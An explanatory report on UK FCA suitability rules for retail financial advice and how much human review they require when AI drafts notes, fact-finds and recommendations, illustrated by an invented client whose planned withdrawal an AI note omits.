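# How much human oversight is enough for AI-assisted suitability assessments in UK retail financial advice

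## How a suitability assessment works and where AI enters it

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates firms that give financial advice in the United Kingdom. Before an adviser recommends a pension or an investment to a member of the public, the firm must carry out a suitability assessment to establish that the recommendation fits the person's objectives, finances, knowledge of investments and ability to bear losses. People used to do all of this work, but AI now does a growing share of the record-keeping, research and drafting. No UK regulator has said how much a person must still do for the result to be acceptable.

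### Advice, guidance and targeted support

Regulated advice centres on the personal recommendation, meaning advice presented as suitable for a particular person. Suppose a woman of 58 has a pension worth £240,000. A government-backed guidance service such as MoneyHelper can explain how pensions work, what she can withdraw and how withdrawals are taxed, but it will not tell her what to do. An adviser will recommend a course of action, such as leaving the pension where it is or moving it into a particular fund and drawing on it from a set date. The suitability rules apply to the adviser's recommendation, and if it was unsuitable she can complain and seek compensation.

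Since 6 April 2026 firms have also been able to offer something in between, called targeted support. The FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) sets out the rules, which allow a firm to make suggestions to groups of consumers who share certain characteristics. A pension provider might write to customers in their late fifties who hold everything in cash and suggest a type of fund. The 58-year-old could receive that letter because she belongs to the group, without anyone having asked about the rest of her life. By early December 2026 nineteen firms had permission to offer targeted support, according to LBC's *Customers ‘to get more support to make informed decisions about their money’*.

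Few consumers use traditional financial advice. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review commissioned by the FCA's board, puts the share at 9%. In the FCA's May 2024 survey, reported in *More people have bank accounts*, 8.6% had used it in the previous twelve months, while 17% had used government-backed guidance.

Cost has a lot to do with the shortage of advice. Mondaq's *Targeted Support And The Advice Gap* traces the shortage to regulatory reforms that took full effect at the end of 2012, which banned commission on most retail investment products and raised the qualifications advisers needed. Standards improved, but advice became more expensive to provide, and many firms turned to clients wealthy enough to pay for it. The FCA's 2025 survey of more than 4,100 advice firms found that a typical adviser has 150 clients, each with about £250,000 under advice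 and bringing in about £2,000 of revenue. The invented client's £240,000 is close to that average.

From 2 June 2027, new FCA rules will make it easier to give "limited scope" advice, which covers one need, such as investing a lump sum, without a review of the client's whole finances. The FCA estimates that more than 200,000 consumers could use it or the new tiers of ongoing service (COVER, *FCA limited scope advice to launch in 2027*, 2026). Limited scope advice still ends in a personal recommendation, so it must be preceded by a suitability assessment.

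### Who does the work, and how much AI they use

In larger firms, the adviser meets the client, makes the recommendation and is responsible for it. A paraplanner, a technical specialist whom the client may never meet, researches the options and usually drafts the documents. A compliance officer checks that the firm's advice meets the rules. The FCA found that only 31% of small firms (one to five advisers) employ a paraplanner, and 36% neither employ one nor buy in the service. In that 36%, the adviser presumably does the paraplanner's job as well. Many firms pay outside consultancies to do their compliance checks.

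Estimates of how widely AI is used in this work depend on the question asked. In 2025, 14% of small firms, 38% of medium-sized firms and 52% of large firms told the FCA they would use AI in their advice processes. Fidelity's *AI adoption accelerates across advice firms* (2026), a survey of advisers published in September, found that 40% worked at firms using or implementing AI for suitability assessments and reporting, up from 11% a year earlier. The share was 62% at firms with six or more client-facing advisers and 24% at smaller firms. In Professional Paraplanner's *Technology Insight* (2026), 63% of paraplanners said in January that their firm used AI, up from 29% the previous May, but that counts any use in the business. AI use is almost certainly growing, but 40% is probably too high for the share of advisers whose firms already use it for suitability work, because Fidelity's figure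 includes firms still setting up a tool.

### From the meeting to the recommendation

An assessment begins with the fact-find, the record of the client's circumstances, aims and attitude to risk. The adviser normally gathers this information in a meeting, and the rest of the assessment depends on it. Note-taking is the most common use of AI in advice firms. In Fidelity's survey, 48% of advisers worked at firms using or implementing AI for transcription and notes, up from 25% in 2025. Some tools also fill in the fact-find. Aveni's *11 AI Automations for Adviser Admin With Compliance Checks*, a vendor's account of its own product, describes software that extracts income, dependants, objectives and attitude to risk from the transcript and enters them in the client's record. The software links each entry to the moment in the meeting it came from, and Aveni tells advisers to confirm the entries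 before saving them.

Paraplanners mostly like AI notes. Several told Professional Paraplanner that these include far more of what the client said than the adviser's own notes did, though another complained of long, repetitive notes that took more time to decipher than the software had saved. Transcription errors are common. A columnist in the US magazine Financial Planning reports that advisers "universally acknowledge" errors in transcripts and summaries, and blames accents, poor microphones and people talking over one another.

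Mistakes of meaning can do more damage. Financial Reporter's *AI can check the file, but it can't judge the advice* describes a case heard of by BareRock, which insures advice firms against claims. A client half-joked about going to Dignitas, the Swiss assisted-dying organisation, rather than into care. The adviser understood the remark, but the AI note recorded suicidal thoughts. The story is second-hand but plausible. The writer, who works at BareRock and used to head case-checking teams, points out that such a note, left uncorrected, could turn a routine complaint into a finding that the firm had failed a vulnerable client.

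A reader who was at the meeting can spot a wrong entry more easily than a missing one. Suppose the 58-year-old tells her adviser that she will need £30,000 in two years and has no other savings to meet it. The recording and transcript include this, but the AI meeting note omits it, and so does the fact-find, which is filled in from the note. Aveni's links would not reveal the omission, because they lead from each fact in the record back to the conversation, and this fact is not in the record.

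The best evidence on how often AI summaries leave out important facts comes from medicine, where AI drafts summaries of patients' records. *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) reports that evaluations now find omissions to be the most common failure in such summaries. Its detector learns from older summaries, written by clinicians, which facts tend to matter, then flags those missing from an AI summary. Two clinicians reviewed its flags for 25 hospital admissions without knowing which system had raised each flag. They found an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, counting any that at least one of them confirmed. The rate will not carry over to pension meetings, because hospital records are much longer, but the type of error will, because in both tasks the software must decide which of many facts to include in a short account.

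The adviser then decides how much risk the client should take, considering both attitude to risk and capacity for loss. Attitude to risk is how much uncertainty the client is willing to accept, and capacity for loss is how much she could lose before her plans fail. The FCA found that around 80% of firms use an external risk-profiling questionnaire as part of how they judge capacity. This is a little worrying because such questionnaires mostly record attitude, and a client who is relaxed about markets may still have £30,000 that she cannot afford to see fall in value.

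*One Size Fits None* (2026) tested investment advice from language models and found that they make the same mistake. The portfolios they proposed followed the client's stated risk tolerance but barely responded to financial resources, time horizon or need for ready money. Access to web search partly helped. The paper leaves to future work tests with client profiles drawn from actual financial data and with longer conversations in which the model asks questions, so the size of the effect in a working advice firm is uncertain. Even if the £30,000 had stayed in the note, it could have had almost no effect on the model's proposal.

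Research comes next and is mainly the paraplanner's work. It involves comparing funds and providers, setting out charges, checking whether an existing pension carries guarantees worth keeping, and projecting how long the money will last. Paraplanners told Professional Paraplanner that they use AI to pull data out of documents and to look things up ("I'm now using it instead of Google"). They complained about its handling of technical points and arithmetic, and one would not trust it with calculations, having yet to see "a correct technical calculation". These remarks date from January 2026 and concern whatever tools each firm had. Newer models may well do better. A paraplanner can at least look up and correct a wrong charge or tax figure.

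The adviser is responsible for the recommendation, even where software has proposed it. In the invented case, the draft recommendation is to keep the client's whole £240,000 in a fund made up mostly of shares until she retires at 67. That would be reasonable for someone with nine years to go and a moderate attitude to risk, but it is wrong for this client because she needs to withdraw £30,000 in two years. If the fund falls by a quarter over that time, to £180,000, she will have £150,000 left after the withdrawal. Had the adviser put £30,000 aside in cash at the start, the remaining £210,000 would have fallen to £157,500, leaving her £7,500 better off, ignoring interest and charges. If the fund then climbs back to its old level, the gap grows to £10,000, because she had to sell holdings once worth £40,000 to raise £30,000.

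### The report, the file check and later reviews

The client receives a suitability report, which sets out what the firm recommends and why it suits them. A paraplanner usually drafts the report and the adviser approves it. In January 2026, 27% of paraplanners were using AI to write part of these reports from client information, up from 22% the previous May, but few were using it to write the whole report. One called it "more of a hindrance" for this task. The co-founder of a firm that sells a drafting tool said its users more than halve the time a report takes, though the firm has a commercial interest in that claim.

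AI has removed some embarrassing faults from these documents. BareRock's examples include the wrong client's name and template fields left in square brackets, which anyone glancing at the page could see. Well-written errors can take their place, or, in Mills's account of language models, output that is plausible without being correct. The 58-year-old's report describes her age, pension and attitude to risk accurately and explains why shares suit a nine-year horizon. It reads well, and a stranger would see nothing on the page to question.

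Little is known about how often such errors reach clients. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports that more than six in ten financial services professionals believe this has happened. The headline, from a US trade site, presents individuals' beliefs as a count of firms. The survey did not inspect any documents, so it shows only that people in the business expect mistakes to get through.

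After the report, some cases go through a file check, in which the compliance officer or an outside consultancy tests whether the advice was suitable on the evidence in the file. Firms told the FCA that they review around 30% of files for initial advice and for replacement business (moving a client from one product to another), and around 20% for ongoing advice. Among small firms, 8% carried out no reviews of initial advice and 22% carried out none of replacement business.

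AI can read every file at little cost, and several services now offer this. The BareRock piece recommends that firms use them to check every file for completeness and structure, but distinguishes a compliant file, which has every document in place, from a suitable one, which shows that the client got the right advice. The 58-year-old's file is compliant in that sense, because it contains the fact-find and the questionnaire, and the report agrees with both.

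Checking software may still miss omissions when it is given the meeting transcript as well. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested this arrangement on clinical notes by having one model read the transcript and the note and flag faults in the note. The checkers did little better than chance at detecting omissions. The paper's explanation is that an open question such as "is anything missing?" gives the model no text to examine. Detection improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but no method tested came close to catching every omission.

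The last step repeats for the roughly 88% of advised clients who pay for ongoing advice. This includes a periodic review, in which the adviser asks what has changed and confirms that the recommendation still suits the client. For most investment business, the review has had to happen at least once a year. The FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice* explains that when the new rules take effect in June 2027, firms will choose the interval themselves, according to each client's needs and objectives. AI tools transcribe the meeting and update the record, much as they do at the start, and the danger is that they update a record that was already wrong. Annual reviews would give the 58-year-old one clear chance, after twelve months, to mention the £30,000 again while there is still time to act on it, but reviews every two years would give her none.

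### The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime

Two general sets of FCA rules apply to all of these steps, and neither was written with AI in mind. The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023 for products then on sale, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must avoid causing them foreseeable harm and help them pursue their financial objectives. The Duty concerns the firm and what happens to the customer, whatever tools the firm used. In guidance for advisers, Fidelity interprets this to mean that a firm whose use of AI influences advice should be able to show how the tool supports good outcomes. In the 58-year-old's case, the firm could hardly call a forced sale in a falling market unforeseeable, since she had told it the date and the amount.

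The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals accountable for areas of a firm's business. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the FCA can act against the person responsible unless they took reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Mills found no firm that wanted this model of accountability changed because of AI, though many were working out how to comply with it as they automate more. Fidelity advises firms to name the senior manager responsible for each AI tool and to enter the tool in their risk register. Practice lags behind this advice. Baxter, in *Providers have 'clear role' to help advice firms with AI governance support*, reports research among 200 advice professionals in which fewer than 5% had a full AI policy, guidelines and sign-off. In the smallest firms, the senior manager responsible for the software may also be the adviser who held the meeting and the only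 person who reads the note.

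## What the advice rules require when software does part of the work

For one kind of pension advice, FCA rules require a qualified person to give the recommendation or check it before the client receives it. For the rest of retail investment advice, no rule requires a person to take part in the individual case. The rules set out what the firm must know about the client and what it must be able to conclude, and the firm decides whether an adviser, a program or both will do the work.

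### What the firm must know and conclude

The suitability rules are in the Conduct of Business Sourcebook (COBS), part of the FCA's Handbook. COBS 9A covers advice on shares, bonds and funds, and most of it comes from MiFID, the European Union's law on investment services. COBS 9 covers advice outside MiFID, including advice on personal pensions. A recommendation to move a pension to a new provider and hold certain funds there can fall under both chapters, which have the same core requirements but differ in detail.

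COBS 9.2.1R requires a firm to take reasonable steps to ensure that a personal recommendation is suitable for its client. The firm must obtain the necessary information about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and investment objectives. That information must give the firm a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation meets the client's objectives, that the client could bear the investment risks financially, and that the client knows enough to understand those risks. A firm that does not obtain the necessary information must not make a recommendation.

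The draft recommendation for the 58-year-old is unsuitable under this rule because it makes no provision for her £30,000 withdrawal. It would be just as unsuitable if her adviser had written up the meeting by hand and forgotten the withdrawal, because suitability doesn't depend on who made the mistake. She would have no complaint under the suitability rules if the £30,000 had been set aside in cash, even if software had done all the work.

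COBS lets a firm rely on what its client has provided unless the firm is aware that the information is manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. This protects an adviser whose client hid a debt, but it would be of little use here, because the client gave the right information and the firm's own software lost it. The firm could argue that nobody there was aware of the gap, but its recording of the meeting would weaken that argument.

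COBS 9A also regulates the tools a firm uses. As part of taking reasonable steps to ensure that client information is reliable, a firm must make sure that any tool used in the assessment is fit for purpose, and must identify and actively mitigate the tool's limitations. The drafters had risk-profiling questionnaires in mind, but the requirement is wide enough to cover an AI note-taker that fills in the fact-find. A firm that knows AI summaries leave things out has identified a limitation and must mitigate it. It can choose how, for example by having the adviser compare the note with the transcript or by asking every client a fixed question about planned withdrawals.

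The suitability report must set out the client's demands and needs, explain why the firm has concluded that the recommendation is suitable, and describe any disadvantages. The conclusion is the firm's, and COBS does not require an adviser to write or sign the report.

### Responsibility for an automated system

Under Article 54 of the EU's 2017 regulation supplementing MiFID, a firm that gives advice "in whole or in part" through an automated or semi-automated system is responsible for the suitability assessment, and that responsibility "shall not be reduced by the use of an electronic system". The regulation stayed in UK law after the country left the EU. In *PS25/13* (2025) the FCA moved the regulation's requirements for firms into its Handbook, where the provision on automated systems is COBS 9A.2.23R.

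"Semi-automated" covers AI-assisted advice, where an adviser approves what software has drafted. "In whole" covers advice with no person involved in the individual case, so the lawmakers evidently thought such advice possible and chose to regulate it. They made the firm responsible for the result, so the 58-year-old's firm cannot pass her complaint to the company that sold it the note-taker, even if the firm has its own claim against that company. But the provision does not specify how much checking is enough, and it does not make human approval a defence.

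COBS 9 has no matching provision, which makes little practical difference, because the duty in 9.2.1R already falls on the firm.

Article 54 also forbids firms to create confusion about their responsibilities in the assessment. This could matter if a firm tells clients that their adviser has assessed their needs when the adviser has only glanced at a draft. The firm would still be responsible for the advice, but it would have misled them about how it produced that advice.

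The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, gave more detail in its 2018 guidelines on suitability. The FCA has told UK firms to keep taking account of EU guidelines from before the UK left the EU. ESMA expects a firm that uses algorithms in advice to document their design, test them before launch and after changes, have a way of detecting errors, and be able to suspend the service if an error is likely to produce unsuitable advice. It also expects the firm to have enough staff and technology to supervise the algorithms through a timely review of the advice they produce. The staff who define the algorithms must understand the reasoning behind them and be able to review the results.

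People do all of this work, but it concerns the system, so a firm could do it without a reviewer seeing a given client's case before the advice goes out. ESMA also wants firms to tell clients how far people are involved and whether the client can ask to deal with a person. A firm that involves no one in individual cases can comply with this by telling its clients so.

### Qualified advisers and the pension transfer exception

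The FCA's Training and Competence sourcebook sets separate rules for individual advisers. Anyone who advises retail clients on investments must pass exams at level 4, roughly the standard of the first year of a degree, within four years of starting. Advisers must then complete 35 hours of professional development a year and hold a certificate, renewed annually, from an FCA-accredited professional body. A qualified person must supervise a trainee's advice until the firm has assessed the trainee as competent.

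The adviser qualification rules apply to employees who carry on particular activities, so they do not cover software. Where a program makes the recommendation and nobody at the firm advises the client, no one has to hold the adviser's qualification for that case. General rules on organisation still require the firm to have competent staff running the service, but they do not specify the level 4 exams. A firm can therefore let a new program advise clients without a qualified supervisor, provided it can show that the advice is suitable, but it cannot do the same with a graduate in her first month.

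AI-assisted advice falls between these cases. An adviser who presents an AI draft to a client as a recommendation is giving advice and must therefore be qualified. The qualification shows that the adviser could have done the assessment, but the competence rules do not specify how much of it the adviser must do. A paraplanner or compliance officer who checks the draft without advising the client does not need the adviser's qualification.

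The rules are different for pension transfers. Under the FCA's *COBS 19 Pensions supplementary provisions*, COBS 19.1 applies to firms that advise retail clients on pension transfers, conversions and opt-outs or that arrange them. These mostly involve giving up a promised income, such as a final-salary pension, for a pot of money whose value can fall. The firm must ensure that a pension transfer specialist, which the Handbook defines as an individual who has passed further exams, gives or checks the advice.

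The FCA has also said that the specialist should check that the advice is complete, confirm that the recommendation suits the client on the information the client has provided, and agree to it in writing before the report goes out. This is the closest the advice rules come to a written standard for human review, but it does not specify how long the specialist should spend or which records to open. A specialist working from a fact-find that omits a planned withdrawal could follow all these steps and miss the problem. However, "the information the client has provided" more naturally means what the client told the firm than what the software kept.

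The 58-year-old has a pot of money and no promised income to give up, so none of this protects her. If she had a final-salary pension and the firm used AI to draft advice on transferring it, a specialist would have to be involved before she received the recommendation.

Under the Certification Regime, which sits alongside the Senior Managers Regime, firms must certify each year that staff in certain roles are fit and proper. These roles include advising retail clients and approving the use of a trading algorithm, but not approving an advice algorithm. This comparison may soon be out of date, because the regulators propose to abolish the Certification Regime, according to Legal 500's *Significant Changes To The Senior Managers And Certification Regime* (2026). The exams and the pension transfer rule are elsewhere in the Handbook, but firms would no longer have to certify advisers' fitness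 each year.

### The 2017 guidance and the 2018 review

Automated advice was a policy aim before language models were good enough to be useful in it. The Financial Advice Market Review, which the Treasury and the FCA published in 2016, looked to technology to make advice cheaper, and the FCA set up an Advice Unit to help firms develop automated services. In September 2017 the FCA published finalised guidance, *FG17/8*, on what it called streamlined advice.

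Streamlined advice is a personal recommendation limited to one or more specific needs, and it does not analyse circumstances that are not directly relevant to them. A service that recommends an investment for a lump sum, for example, need not consider the client's life insurance. The guidance covers advice given face to face, by telephone or online, and full or partial automation does not lower the standard. Firms must collect enough information for the recommendation they are making and screen out people the service does not suit. An online service needs questions designed to reveal when a client needs something else, which an adviser could notice during a meeting.

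In May 2018 the FCA published two reviews of how such services worked in practice. One covered seven firms offering online discretionary management, in which the client answers questions on a website and the firm invests the money without seeking approval for each trade. The other covered three firms that gave advice only through automated channels. The suitability rules apply to both kinds of service.

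Many of the online managers did not properly evaluate clients' knowledge and experience, investment objectives or capacity for loss, and some did not ask about knowledge and experience at all. The FCA also criticised how firms explained their charges, kept client information up to date and identified vulnerable customers, and found that the automated advisers' fact-finding was weak. It concluded that automated services must meet the same standards as traditional ones.

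The review covered only ten firms, and the market has changed since, so it is poor evidence of how common these faults are now. It is better evidence of the regulator's attitude. The FCA found that the firms' software was doing the assessment badly and told them to ask better questions and keep better information, but it did not require them to involve an adviser in each case.

### Whether lawful automation means there is no minimum

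This history makes it easy to argue that UK rules set no minimum level of human involvement. If a firm may lawfully give advice with no adviser involved in the individual case, it can hardly be unlawful to give the same advice with an adviser who does a little. Any other reading would create an odd incentive, because a firm whose reviewers did too little could comply by removing them.

The advice rules seem to allow software to give advice without a human adviser, except on pension transfers. The advice must still be suitable, and the firm must have a reasonable basis for believing that each recommendation suits the client. Permission to run a service without advisers is not evidence that a particular system is good enough to run that way. Data protection law has a separate test, meaningful human involvement, which can apply to the same decision.

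Critics of the inference object that the earlier services asked every client fixed questions and applied fixed rules to the answers, so two clients who gave the same answers got the same recommendation. A language model can respond differently to the same facts, omit one of them, or invent something the client never said. They argue that the FCA became comfortable with automation that firms could inspect, and that this should not automatically extend to systems firms cannot inspect.

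The objection is strongest on testing. Suppose a rules-based service asks whether the client will need any of the money within five years and keeps that amount in cash. A tester can read the rule, try a few answers on either side of five years and be nearly certain how it will treat every future client. With a language model, the tester has to sample. If 300 realistic test cases produce no unsuitable recommendation, the firm can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 cases without a failure only about one time in twenty. A 1% failure rate would still mean about ten unsuitable recommendations per 1,000 clients.

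Even that bound holds only if the test cases resemble real clients and the software stays the same. A firm can fix its model's version and settings, which limits how much the output varies for identical inputs, but real clients' inputs always differ. One client may say she needs £30,000 in two years, while another mentions in passing that she has promised to pay for her son's wedding the summer after next.

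The older systems were predictable but could still be unsafe. In 2018, some questionnaires left out capacity for loss and so failed every client who had little of it. Such a fault is easier to find than a language model's mistakes, because anyone who reads the questions can see what is missing, and one change fixes it for every client. A language model's mistakes are scattered across cases, so finding one does not lead to the rest. But a model in conversation can follow up the remark about the wedding, which a fixed questionnaire would not capture.

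Firms can also combine the two, using a language model to talk to the client and fixed rules to turn the resulting record into a recommendation. The rules prevent the last step from adding made-up details, but the record can contain them. The 58-year-old's case would still go wrong, because the system would correctly apply the rules to a fact-find that did not record the withdrawal.

The objection therefore does not show that the rules set a minimum level of human oversight. COBS does not distinguish between fixed rules and language models. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports, citing an FCA publication from October 2026, that the FCA has chosen to apply its existing requirements to AI without writing new ones. But the objection does change what a firm must be able to show. A firm using a fixed questionnaire can establish the reasonable basis largely by inspecting the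 design, while a firm using a language model needs test results, checks on individual cases, or both. A small firm that bought its software from a vendor and has no test results of its own has little to rely on except its reviewer, so in practice it may need a person to check each case, even though no rule explicitly requires it.

### The rules from June 2027

From March to 22 May 2026, the FCA consulted on replacing its suitability chapters, COBS 9 and 9A, with one set of common rules (*CP26/10*, 2026). It published the final rules on 2 December in *PS26/27* (2026). They take effect on 2 June 2027 in a new chapter, COBS 9C. Until then, COBS 9 and 9A still apply.

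The March proposals were less prescriptive on almost every point. Firms would need "sufficient" information about the client, rather than the "necessary" information the present rules require. They would not always have to assess knowledge and experience, provided the target market for the type of product reasonably includes people with no experience of investing. A single concept of attitude to risk would replace the overlapping terms in the two chapters, and firms could judge it without complex tools or detailed questionnaires. The FCA also proposed to retire the 2017 guidance, move its principles of proportionality into the rules and support them with new case studies.

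Under the joint statement from the FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service, a firm giving limited scope advice need consider only the information relevant to that advice. Its approach to attitude to risk should be proportionate, and it does not have to use psychometric tools. Suitability reports can be concise and can refer the client back to risk warnings in earlier documents. The statement does not mention AI or automated systems. Rule 9C.1.2R in the consultation draft of COBS 9C did mention AI, but only the version made in December will bind firms.

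The limited scope advice reforms change how much discretion a firm has in assessing suitability. They do not create a new regulated activity, as Investment International's *FCA unveils limited scope advice reforms* points out. The consultation's wording does not settle who exercises that discretion when AI is part of the process. The March summary says "advisers" are expected to consider sufficient information. In a meeting, the adviser judges when she has heard enough. With a fixed questionnaire, the designer makes that judgement in advance for every client. A language model conducting the conversation would make it for each client, by deciding whether to ask another question. Under the older rule, a reviewer can compare the record with a rough checklist. Under the "sufficient" standard, the reviewer has to judge whether the software stopped too early, which is harder because the record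 contains only what the software asked.

The change on attitude to risk could also remove a cross-check. Many firms now hold both a client's completed questionnaire and a note of the meeting, so a reviewer can compare the two. If a firm uses the new freedom to drop the questionnaire, the reviewer may have nothing to compare with the note except the recording. If AI wrote the note, a reviewer who doesn't go back to the recording would see only the AI's account of the meeting. The questionnaire would not have revealed the 58-year-old's withdrawal, but it could show a client's caution that the note had left out.

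The choice of scope matters more when advice is narrow. Suppose the 58-year-old asks only which fund her pension should be in. Her mortgage and her will may not affect the answer, but the £30,000 does, because it determines how much of the money can stay in shares for nine years. A service that asked only about her attitude to risk and her retirement date would be quick and cheap, but its recommendation would be unsuitable under both the old and new rules.

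Some in the industry expect technology to make the new services profitable. Rob Hillock of Broadstone, a consultancy, told Investment International that firms should "harness technology" to offer affordable advice. Rachel Vahey of AJ Bell, an investment platform, doubted that cutting paperwork would be enough to make less wealthy clients worth serving, and noted that advisers "will still be on the hook if something goes wrong". If she is right about the economics, firms will look for other savings, and an obvious one is the hours that advisers and paraplanners spend on each case.

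The FCA has published examples of good practice and will consult in January 2027 on case studies for limited scope advice, LBC reports. Neither the present chapters nor the joint statement contains an example in which software conducts the fact-find and a person checks it, so including one would give firms something new. In the meantime, the FCA is encouraging firms to tell it if they plan to offer limited scope advice or to review clients' arrangements less than once a year.

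## What the FCA has said about human oversight of AI

The rules set no minimum level of human involvement for most retail advice, so a firm that wants to know how much checking is enough has to look at the FCA's other statements. In a June 2026 speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi said that accountability must remain clear and called for "the right human oversight", a phrase that does not specify how much. In another statement that month, the FCA ruled out new regulations for AI and promised examples of good and poor practice, including in how firms oversee AI.

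Two longer documents followed, the Mills Review in July and the promised examples in October. Neither binds firms as a Handbook rule does. The October examples are the FCA's account of what it has seen firms do well and badly. The Review is advice to the FCA, which can reject it. But the Review gives much more detail on what the person overseeing the AI does, so firms may be tempted to treat it as the standard.

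### The five levels of the Mills Review

The FCA's Board asked Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. He drew on 140 written submissions, meetings with firms and regulators, and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. In his foreword, Mills leaves decisions on the recommendations to the Board and Executive, and the Review's web page, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (FCA, 2026), lists all seven as matters for the Board "to consider". When the Review was published, FCA chair Ashley Alder praised it and said the recommendations built on work already under way, but his statement did not commit the FCA to any of them.

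The Review grades uses of AI by what the person still has to do. It takes this autonomy spectrum from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues on AI agents in general. The table below gives the version Mills applies to firms, with one of his customer-facing examples for each level and his verdict on the two general regimes that matter most to advisers.

| Level and human role | Division of work | Example | Senior Managers Regime and Consumer Duty |
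|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The person uses AI as a tool | An adviser uses AI to summarise fact-finds or draft suitability letters | Operate effectively |
| 2. Collaborator | The person and AI work together | An analyst and AI develop an investment thesis | Operate effectively |
| 3. Consultant | AI recommends, the person decides | AI compares products across the market and recommends; the adviser directs and signs off | Operate effectively |
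| 4. Approver | AI prepares, the person authorises | AI switches a customer's savings; the customer authorises each step | Increasing complexity |
| 5. Observer | AI acts within set boundaries, the person monitors | AI resolves customer service requests; staff review quality and complaints | Pressure point |

Advisers appear in these examples only at levels 1 and 3. In the level 4 examples for customer-facing work, the customer authorises the AI's actions. The Review therefore has no example of software preparing a whole recommendation for an adviser to authorise, which is what an advice firm wanting to save more time is most likely to adopt next.

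The level 1 example is already common practice, and it also covers the AI meeting note that left out the 58-year-old's £30,000. Mills recognises that level 1 carries risks of inaccuracy and misplaced reliance, but he treats it as the easiest level to govern because the person stays close to the decision and takes the next step. In this case, the adviser took that step from a faulty record, so a low level on the spectrum does not mean a low risk of unsuitable advice.

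The levels also describe tasks, and a suitability assessment contains several, so one firm can work at more than one level. It might use AI at level 1 to write up the meeting and at level 3 to compare funds, and software at level 5 to monitor the portfolio. The cautious approach is to grade each step separately and pay most attention to any step whose output is used later without being checked.

Another limit of the spectrum is that it is a poor guide to how much testing a system needs, though it is useful for tracking how the adviser's job changes. Mills separates autonomy from automation, so a firm that adds AI to an already automatic process, such as a loan decision, hardly moves along the spectrum because the person's role does not change. On that reasoning, an online advice service that replaces its fixed questionnaire with a language model stays roughly where it was, yet the firm would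 need far more evidence that the service works.

### Two descriptions of level 3

The Mills Review describes level 3 in two ways. Its table of firm activities and its chart of regulatory strain both use "AI recommends, human decides". The diagram that introduces the spectrum uses "AI leads, human gives guidance", and its example is an AI that builds a plan for switching products and asks for the user's preferences. The descriptions may differ because the diagram takes its examples from consumers' dealings with AI and the table takes its examples from the work of a firm's staff.

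An adviser's signature means something different under each description. Suppose the software compares funds for the 58-year-old and proposes keeping all £240,000 in shares. If the adviser decides, she considers the proposal alongside what she knows of the client and the alternatives, and she could reject it, so her signature records a judgement about this client.

Suppose instead that the AI leads and the adviser guides it. The software asks whether she prefers low-cost funds, whether to exclude any providers and how much to hold overseas. It builds the recommendation around her answers and she signs it. She could answer every question sensibly without considering whether the client will need cash. Her signature shows only that she guided the software and accepted the result. In both cases the client's file contains the same report, signed by the same adviser.

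The Review's own advice example, in which the adviser "directs and signs off", fits either description. Signing off also appears in its account of level 4. The introductory diagram describes the level 4 approver as someone who "signs off key steps", and one level 4 example is a senior manager signing off regulatory returns that AI has prepared. An adviser who approves a finished draft could therefore be at level 3 or level 4. Mills finds that the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty work well at level 3 but become harder to apply at level 4.

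Some other level 3 examples involve even less contact with individual cases. In one, AI recommends lending decisions on small businesses and underwriters "guide edge cases". In another, AI sorts compliance alerts and proposes which to escalate, while staff set the risk appetite. An advice firm that copied the lending example would have its advisers look only at unusual cases, which is known as exception review. The 58-year-old's file describes a client with a moderate attitude to risk and nine years to retirement, so it would not look unusual. Nobody would read it before she received the advice, and the firm could still describe its process as level 3.

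A firm should therefore hesitate to rely on the label "human decides". It can learn more by asking whether the adviser had the information and time to reach a different recommendation. The label is fair if she had both and used them. But if she read a well-written draft and saw no reason to object, she was an approver, even if the firm's policy describes her as the decision-maker.

### Where the Review expects strain

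Mills assesses the main regulatory regimes at each level. The Senior Managers Regime operates effectively at level 3, though it may require "effective human challenge of AI output". At level 4 accountability is still clear, but overseeing the process becomes harder. At level 5 a firm is likely to find it difficult to prove meaningful human control.

The condition at level 3 matters more than the verdict beside it. The Review is referring to a senior manager who can show that advisers regularly question and change AI recommendations, not one who has only a record of approvals.

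The Consumer Duty follows the same pattern. At level 3, the Review raises questions about fair value and about suitability "across segments", meaning groups of customers. At level 4, it becomes harder to demonstrate suitability and the customer's consent and understanding. By level 5, continuous decision-making may make it hard to show what outcomes customers are getting.

These verdicts apply less directly to financial advice than they appear to. The Review covers suitability under the Consumer Duty, and its level-by-level chart has no row for the COBS suitability rules. COBS 9 and 9A appear in a footnote to a discussion of AI tools that operate outside regulation. Judging whether a product suits a segment means looking at a group, whereas COBS requires a recommendation to suit the individual client. A firm could have good results across its clients in their late fifties and still have given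 one 58-year-old unsuitable advice.

The concern about consent also applies mainly when the customer gives the approval and lets an agent move her money. When an adviser gives the approval, the client still receives a suitability report and chooses whether to act on it. But the firm has a harder time showing why it believed the advice was suitable, since software did the reasoning and the adviser's part was brief.

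According to the chart, accountability remains clear even at level 5, only "harder to exercise". But in the text, Mills warns that without guidance a gap could open in which the regulator cannot tell who was in practice responsible, or the responsible person cannot exercise real control. The two statements are compatible if "clear" means only that a name appears on the firm's statement of responsibilities. At a firm with 1,000 automated cases, the senior manager for advice is easy to identify, but it is less obvious what she could have done about any one case.

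He says the problem could ease because future models may be less opaque and better assurance tools, including checks before launch and during use, could help senior managers show that they took reasonable steps. Firms told him they wanted clearer guidance on what those steps are.

The Review's verdicts are an informed judgement. It "agrees with most respondents" that the Senior Managers Regime is robust up to level 3. Many of those respondents are firms that would rather keep the present rules than face new ones, though that doesn't make them wrong. The research commissioned for the Review covered consumers' attitudes and other countries' approaches, but did not measure how often staff notice that an AI recommendation is faulty. The finding that the regimes "operate effectively" at level 3 means that responsibility is still easy to assign, not that advisers at that level catch the errors.

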